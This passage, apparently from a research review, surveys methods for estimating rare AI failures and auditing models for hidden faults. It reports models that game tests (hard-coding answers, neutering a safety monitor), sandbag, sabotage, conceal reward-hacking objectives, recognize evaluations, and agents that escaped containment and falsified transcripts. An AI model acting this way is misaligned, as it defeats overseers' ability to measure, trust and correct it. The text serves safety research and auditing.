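In other cases the model is deterministic, and a behavior is rare because few inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python code ending in a colon. To get the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000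 and one in a billion and allowed each method only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, does not search for such inputs. It splits each final activation into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The calculation is valid if the two parts are independent. The importance sampling methods did best, followed by the decomposition. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was barely better than guessing a constant.

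Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so before ranking the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an inspector of a real model wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same benchmark without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and returned zero, an especially dangerous error in a safety estimate. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they aren't.

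Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It multiplies the probability of getting somewhat close by the probability of getting closer from there, and so on. Nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. This method was usually less biased than the decomposition but more erratic from token to token. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the decomposition did better because of its upward bias. A company worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the decomposition for that reason.

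Any method that searches for inputs has limits. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate how rare such an input is. A hidden trigger in a model might be just as hard to find. Estimates from internal structure are attractive because they might still work in that case.

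### Forecasting the worst query

A company may also want to know how a model will behave when it goes from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. This probability can be small but positive even if the model behaved well in every response anyone checked. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises.

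The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the score of the worst of n queries grows linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose the top query in 100 has a score of −2 and the top query in 1,000 has a score of −1.5. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5:

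| Queries | Score of the worst | Chance of the behavior on that query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have found none that worked more than about 1% of the time, but should expect one that works nearly 20% of the time after launch.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. To save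 computation, most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, as a stand-in for useful instructions.

They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and tested with multiple-choice questions whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. When no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. This result is useful as a warning, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting over hundreds of steps.

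All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions between the test and unseen sets, so nearly all the unseen queries were rewordings of questions already tested.

### Estimating from structure without a proof

ARC's approach, which it calls heuristic arguments or mechanistic estimation, is meant to work from the weights, as a proof does, without having to cover the worst case. In the sum with 1,000 leftover terms, a proof has to allow for a total of −10. A heuristic argument would treat the terms' signs as unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and so estimate a total near zero. If that estimate is wrong, ARC thinks some structure must explain the error and can be used to improve the estimate.

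The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the main rule of heuristic arguments as never assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Its example is whether whole numbers below 2^30, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 540 even counts and 460 odd ones, the scores total +80, and sampling gives an estimate of 80/1,000, or 0.08. The heuristic argument starts by assuming that even and odd counts are equally likely and that one number reveals nothing about another. The unchecked numbers therefore add an expected total of zero, and the estimate is 80/2^30, or less than one in ten million.

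An inspector worried about deception has good reason to want an estimate that never uses observed behavior to predict unobserved behavior. Sampling would completely miss the deception of a model that behaves well only when it is watched. This kind of estimate doesn't have that weakness, provided its assumptions about the weights are sound.

The latest results are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of feed-forward layers and estimated their average output over random inputs without running a single input through them:

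1. Start from the known distribution of the inputs, a multidimensional bell curve.
2. At each layer, calculate how the weights change the mean and spread of the activations, along with corrections for how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.
3. At each nonlinear step, approximate the function with a series of polynomials and update these quantities.
4. Read the average off at the output.

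For a fixed number of layers, the method provably reaches a given average error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

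The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold and compared their method with random sampling, using 5,695 samples so that both took similar computation. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000.

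But these networks have random weights and haven't been trained. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, so the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect that information during training, as each structure forms. One reason is that cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The *Mike's-Eye View* says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate.

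Even a successful estimator would need a precise definition of the bad event, and the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* treats building a reliable catastrophe detector as a separate problem. One commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that explanations found by searching for what makes a model perform well need not cover scheming, because scheming in training doesn't affect performance. In reply, someone who has since returned to ARC says ARC's answers are much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, which seems fair given how far random networks are from GPT-5.6.

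The theorem limits the average error over random networks, but the error on any one network could be much larger. The results therefore don't yet bound any particular model's behavior.

### When memory links the runs

The rule of three assumes independent runs. The billing agent's runs aren't independent, because one bad line in its notes can affect every later session.

Part of the rule still holds. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance of failure at each run, given everything that happened before it, including what is in memory. Each run stays clean with probability 1 − p, which is at most e^(−p). So the chance that all n runs are clean and these risks add up to 3 or more is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. After 3,000 clean runs, the company can therefore still say, with 95% confidence, that the average risk over those runs was at most 0.1%. But it can no longer extend that bound to the next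 runs, because they will start with different notes.

To bound the failure rate of future agents, the company has to count each agent's whole history as one sample. Suppose the 3,000 runs came from 30 copies of the agent, each of which started fresh and built up its own notes over 100 runs. The copies are independent, even though the runs within each copy aren't. If none of the 30 copies failed, the upper bound is about 3/30, so as many as 10% of new copies could fail at some point in their first 100 runs, and the bound doesn't cover later runs.

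The estimate of unseen behavior can also be too low when one copy repeats a new behavior. If an odd note makes a copy do something new, that copy may do it 50 times. The behavior then isn't among the types that appeared exactly once, so it adds nothing to the estimate, even though another copy might produce the same kind of surprise. The inspector should instead count the types that appeared in exactly one copy's history and divide by 30.

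Wiping the memory after each run would restore independence but make the agent less useful. Starting every test from the same saved notes file would also restore independence, but the bound would then apply only to the agent's behavior when it starts from that file.

### When actions change the situation

The bound can fail when an agent's actions have effects that outlast the run. For example, after a month of changes by the billing agent, the repository may contain code that no test included. Effects within a run don't invalidate the bound, as long as the test environment responds as the real one would.

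A weaker bound is available if the company can limit the difference. Suppose a share u of real runs start in situations the tests never covered, and every other situation is at most k times as common in real use as it was in the tests. Then:

failure rate in use ≤ k × (failure rate in tests) + u

With a test bound of 0.1%, k = 10 and u = 2%, the agent could fail in up to 3% of real runs. Most of that comes from u, which further testing in the old situations would not reduce. The company would have to estimate k and u by comparing real tasks with test tasks, and small differences can matter. The reworded question about xenophobic attitudes was about two million times as likely to get a harmful answer as the original.

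Importance sampling has another problem with long runs. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by multiplying the correction p(x)/q(x) over all the turns, but haven't tested this. If each correction were either 2 or ½, the product over 50 turns could range from about 10^−15 to 10^15. The estimate would then depend on a few samples with enormous corrections, which the inspector might never draw. Estimates would still be right on average, but any single one could be far too low.

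Jones and colleagues suggest rerunning their forecasts on live traffic after launch, which would update the estimates as the agent encounters new situations. A forecast made before launch only estimates what would happen with more queries like those already sampled.

### Adversaries and recognized tests

An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, 3,000 tests have about a 5% chance of missing it, and an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule of three is based on the same calculation.

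Average-case proofs have the same gap. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy for the four-number model limits the inputs it gets wrong to just under 790,000, but an attacker who found one of them could use it every time. To protect against an attacker, the proof would have to show that there are no such inputs, or that the failures can't do much damage. The limit on refunds protects in the second way, by capping the damage.

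A model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them. If a model recognizes a fraction r of n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other (1 − r)n runs provide evidence about how it acts when it believes the task is real, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If the model recognizes 90% of 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognizes them all, the tests put no limit on what it does elsewhere. Even the 1% bound assumes that the unrecognized tests are typical of real work, and they may not be if they were the easiest or shortest ones.

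To get around this, Wu and Hilton suggest building a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in use, then estimating the chance of catastrophe over the whole distribution. This would work even if the model could tell tests from real use, because the distribution would include the real inputs. But the probabilities could be extremely small. If the model misbehaved only after seeing a particular sequence of three tokens, and the distribution drew tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000, the sequence would appear at a given place once in 10^15 inputs. The benchmark for these methods covers probabilities only down to one in a billion, for small models choosing a single token.

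## Measuring what inspectors miss by planting known faults

An inspector who finds four faults in a model can't say what share of its faults that is, because nobody knows how many it has. Researchers can get around this by planting faults themselves. They train a hidden behavior into a model, give the model to inspectors who don't know what the behavior is, and count how often the inspectors find it. Security researchers had already proposed this for ordinary software, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes adding security holes to a program on purpose to learn how many of them the testers catch.

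In an auditing game, researchers plant a known fault in a model, which they then call a model organism, and test whether inspectors can find the fault. A good game also includes models with no planted faults, because otherwise an inspector could get a perfect score by reporting a fault in every model. The share of planted faults that inspectors find estimates their detection rate, which largely determines how reassuring it should be when an inspection finds nothing.

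### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a model's answers during training, in place of human judges. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the researchers planted this objective in two stages:

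1. They trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fake paper from the University of Oxford. The fake paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found its hidden objective. The teams could choose from several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the successes to inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active.

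A human team can play only once, because afterward it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests AI agents, which can start fresh every time, on the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

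With four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, at least one would already succeed about 43% of the time. So either the parallel agents tended to fail for the same reasons, or the pooling step sometimes failed to select a right answer that one of them had found. The 42% may also overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used this game to develop them.

The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way of searching the training data for text that revealed the fault. If so, the agents' success may not carry over to faults that arise by accident, which will rarely come with documents describing them.

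Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that writes tests for a specified behavior. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. Another agent looked for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person then had to read the many worrying transcripts it produced.

### Finding the cause without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Marks game in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they picked because it had no knowledge of the original paper. To win, the agent had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so noticing a habit such as the chocolate wasn't enough.

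Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and read descriptions of the activations throughout the reply. In some of them, the habit was described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

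The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder only on general text, yet some of the descriptions named the fake Oxford study. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it probably inherited this information. An inspector with access to the weights can legitimately use this method, since it would also work on a real model.

The choice of layer is a bigger obstacle to generalizing from this result. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An inspector looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to read.

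The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found. An auditor could therefore correctly identify why the model misbehaves but find only some of its quirks.

More evidence didn't always help either. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the fake Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with data from the later stages spent their time there because they seemed to assume that misalignment comes from those stages.

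### One inspector, 56 models

A single target can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented reports that described it. They then trained every version not to confess. For half of the versions, this training also penalized confessions directly, which made those versions harder to audit.

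The inspector was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. It won if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs won |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
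| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioral audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models whose training had penalized confessions, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering toward honesty did badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

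Internal tools did raise the agent's success rate in some cases. In one version of a model that was skeptical of laws to regulate AI, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

These scores depend on the agent doing the inspection as well as on the tool. One target model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, which was a good clue. But the agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

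The scores also barely measure false alarms. The agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so the wrong ones don't count against it. Every model in the benchmark has something planted in it, so the scores don't show how often the agent would report a fault where none was planted. The 58% would be less reassuring to a company that had to act on all ten guesses.

### What happens when some of the models are innocent

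In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game that penalized false accusations. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three innocent models with harmless oddities. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception.

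The team caught one of the two sandbaggers but accused all three innocent models, so it was right about one model in five. The probes gave the correct signal on one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right.

Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training worked less well for detecting sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's abilities accurately may not need to know which models were sandbagging.

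Anthropic did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 audit transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict. The auditor judged all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about each saboteur and less than 50% suspicion of each benign model.

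Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged individual acts of sabotage correctly, but it lost that evidence when it averaged scores and summarized thousands of transcripts. The human found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

Three saboteurs are also a very small sample. An auditor with a true detection rate of 37% would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% even though the auditor cleared both benign models. The five models also came from one research group, so they aren't really independent draws from the saboteurs a company might one day face.

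### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture estimates how many faults remain unfound by comparing what different inspectors found. Ecologists use it to count animals by tagging the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has tags.

Suppose Alice and Bob inspect the billing agent separately. Alice finds 20 faults, Bob finds 15, and 6 faults are on both lists. Bob therefore found 6 of Alice's 20, or 30%. If he also found 30% of all the faults, his 15 are 30% of the total:

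estimated total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together they have seen 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 faults, so about 21 remain.

With numbers this small, statisticians prefer a corrected version called Chapman's estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) states the formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 at the end. Here it gives 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. The usual standard error is about 10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 27 to 67. Alice and Bob have already seen 29 faults, so between 0 and 38 could remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

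A larger problem is that Alice and Bob may miss the same faults. Let N be the true number of faults, a and b the chances that Alice and Bob find a given fault, and c the chance that both find it. The estimate then comes out at about

N × (a × b) / c

This equals N only if c = a × b, meaning the two inspectors' successes are independent. If Bob is more likely to find the faults Alice finds than other faults, c is larger than a × b and the estimate is too low.

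Suppose the agent has 100 faults, and 50 of them appear only when the notes file contains a certain kind of line. Alice and Bob both test the agent with an empty notes file, so neither can see those 50. Of the other 50, Alice finds 40% and Bob finds 30%, independently. That gives 20 faults for Alice, 15 for Bob and 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 in common, the same numbers as above. The formula again gives 21 remaining faults, but the true number is 71, and Alice and Bob could not have detected the error from their two lists.

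Theodoro (2026), who works on a commercial AI gateway, measured this kind of failure on a related problem in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The paper used three incomplete logs of an agent's actions to estimate how many actions were missing from all three. When the logs lost records independently, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the simulation made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the logs could never record, that rate fell to 18.7%, and the intervals were barely wider.

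In a live test, Theodoro combined two logs of the agent's activity with a different kind of evidence, a record of the system's final state. The intervals contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs (or 269 of 300, if the runs excluded for technical problems count as failures). With the two activity logs alone, the intervals contained it in 10 runs.

That is a warning for anyone who plans to use two copies of the same AI model as Alice and Bob. In AuditBench, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. Two inspectors limited to those methods would probably both have missed it, and their estimate of the remaining faults would have left it out.

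The estimate can also be too high if Alice and Bob divide the work, if they describe the same fault too differently for anyone to match the descriptions, or if their lists contain false alarms. Each of these reduces the overlap relative to the length of the lists. The method also assumes that the faults don't change, so it suits a fixed set of weights better than an agent that rewrites its notes every night.

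### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting faults lets researchers estimate more directly how many faults inspectors have missed. Suppose researchers plant 20 faults, and inspectors find 10 of them and 12 natural faults. If natural faults are as likely to be found as planted ones, the inspectors have found half of them, so there are 24 natural faults and 12 remain. If natural faults are half as likely to be found, there are 48 and 36 remain. The main objection to auditing games is that nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

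There is good evidence that some planted faults are unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 33 altered models and subtracted each original model's activations from those of its altered version. The differences revealed what the extra training was about, even on unrelated text. Training on one narrow topic seems to affect a model's activations on all kinds of text. Ordinary training covers many topics, so it should leave much weaker traces of any one. They recommended mixing in plenty of unrelated data when planting a fault.

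Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters by using seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. The same quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

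Quirks were usually harder to find when they were planted more realistically. Those that the researchers worked into the data for a model's original preference training were generally among the hardest. The researchers also trained fresh models from a different family to imitate the altered ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. The best results also depended on comparing the altered model with a clean original, which a company auditing its newest model often doesn't have.

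But crude planting can also make a fault harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published test models had lost much of their ability to chat or explain themselves. They looked at 19 models using the logit lens, a method that converts activations from the middle of the network directly into predicted words. The logit lens revealed a model's quirk better when the model had kept more of the original's general ability. So a tool could fail on a damaged test model and still work on a healthy one with a natural fault.

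The bias could therefore go either way, although the evidence that planted faults are too easy to find looks stronger so far. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, with the same 14 behaviors. Reporting that whole range makes more sense than picking one number from it as the detection rate.

Some researchers have looked for faults that nobody planted for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

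Asking a censored model to judge whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and used less compute. Several techniques made the models more truthful, but none eliminated the false answers.

This is encouraging for probes, since they worked on a fault that interpretability researchers did not plant. But the developers trained the censorship in on purpose, so it isn't an accident of training. The researchers also knew which subjects to ask about, so the study tests whether a tool can recognize a lie on a known topic, which is easier than discovering that a model lies about something.

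Auditors have also found faults that nobody planted. The red-teaming agent from Bricken and colleagues found a tendency in Claude 4 that Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Natural language autoencoders helped explain why an early Claude Opus 4.6 switched into Russian. We can't calculate a detection rate from cases like these, because nobody knows how many other natural faults the same audits missed.

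### Faults that need tools, memory or time

No published auditing game appears to have planted a fault that shows up only through an agent's tools, only through its memory or only late in a long run. The sabotaging models that Treutlein and colleagues trained come closest, because they did most of their damage while using coding tools. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model got the monitor running by making it detect nothing. But these models also sabotaged some ordinary answers, and one completed "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. A few AuditBench behaviors, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic, build up over a conversation, but they need only several turns of chat.

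The closest work on memory tests a screening model rather than running an auditing game. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give an agent a bad goal. Having a model screen the agent's memory entries reduced how often a later agent acted on that goal from 71% to 34% of runs. An auditor would have to work out that memory was the place to look, but the screener was given the entries to judge.

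Researchers could build such a game using, as planted faults, the pairs of memory and prompt updates that Zhang and colleagues found to be safe separately but unsafe together. The inspectors would get an agent with one update from a pair already in place, along with other agents whose updates are harmless in every combination.

Inspectors would need much larger token budgets than in current games. The AuditBench agent writes 25,000 tokens per investigation, half the length of one 50,000-token run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token with a natural language autoencoder becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

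Waiting for the fault to appear could take even longer. Suppose the billing agent conceals a failed test only when its notes contain a certain kind of line and a test fails for a new reason. If the first happens in 1 session out of 50, the second happens in 1 out of 40, and the two are independent, the fault appears in 1 session out of 2,000. An inspector who watches 100 ordinary sessions then has about a 5% chance of seeing it. A tool that could detect the tendency from the model's internals without triggering it would be very valuable, but no game has yet tested whether a tool can do this.

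## Whether interpretability can keep pace

Researchers who plant a fault can keep the test model unchanged while inspectors work on it. The billing agent keeps changing, because its developer releases a new model every few months and the agent edits its notes in between. People who ask whether interpretability can keep pace with such systems may have any of these standards in mind:

- Coverage: researchers explain as large a share of each new system as they did of the previous one.
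- Detection: inspectors catch as large a share of its serious problems.
- Timeliness: inspectors finish before the system has changed.

Interpretability can keep pace by one measure and fall behind by another. Suppose researchers label 3% of a model's billion features, catch half of its serious faults and finish in six weeks. Three months later the developer releases a model with ten billion features. If researchers label 300 million of them, coverage is still 3%, but the number of unlabeled features has grown from 970 million to 9.7 billion. The share of serious faults they catch could rise to 80% if someone builds a good probe for the most common fault, or fall to 20% if the new faults are unfamiliar. A six-week inspection is fast enough for weights that stay fixed for three months, but too slow for a notes file that the agent rewrites every night.

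The 3% estimate is based on figures in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

The best evidence that coverage could hold up as models grow comes from Cammarata, who retrained an old image model with modern architectural improvements. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In larger versions, a single car neuron split into neurons for particular kinds of car. He reports similar results in very large language models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But Henry (2026) points out in *Unread,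 Not Unreadable* that Cammarata calls his one graph of a trillion-parameter model a hand-picked slice, and that Cammarata and his colleagues had not yet begun full audits at that scale.

Inspecting even a small part of a model can improve detection of misbehavior. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. The researchers then looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with one that introduced it as real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. Steering away from some of them also led it to misbehave in as many as 8–9% of scenarios, though most settings gave 0–5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect,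 so the misbehavior probably wasn't just caused by disrupting the model.

Henry notes from Anthropic's report that even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, whose rate was about 11%. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, the behavioral test had measured a misbehavior rate of zero, and a crude intervention on the model's activations showed that this was too low.

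Inspection can come too late. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their containment environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

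Better tools will help with such a case later only if someone keeps the model's weights and lets investigators run them. A method that needs fewer resources might have given a warning in time. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time.

### A race with a date attached

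Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He hoped for a checkup, like an MRI scan for models, that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching that within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

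By those estimates, the powerful systems would probably arrive first. In his essay, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use some of that time to advance interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He also stressed that partial progress helps, since each advance makes some problems easier to find.

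Anthropic set itself an earlier goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company could meet this goal without explaining most of any model, since it only requires detecting problems. With 2027 a few weeks away, the goal looks out of reach. Auditing agents still miss many planted faults, and nobody knows what share of natural faults anyone catches, so Anthropic couldn't show that it had detected most problems even if it had.

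### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) reaches a different conclusion and explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress had disappointed the team, and most techniques struggled with the behavior that now mattered, which involved large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. The team thinks sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool calls make the algorithm to be explained much more complicated. It also saw no sign that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders was going away, and backup mechanisms made knockout experiments hard to interpret.

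The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, such as models behaving differently when they recognize a test. It picks a version it can measure on a current model and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the written reasoning. More complicated methods have to beat these. The team's main example is the Sonnet 4.5 case, where the best method was a steering direction from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders didn't beat it, despite years of work on them.

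The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was similar. In 2024 it spent much of its time improving their reconstruction and sparsity scores without knowing how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. It learned more from testing predictions, such as its expectation that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

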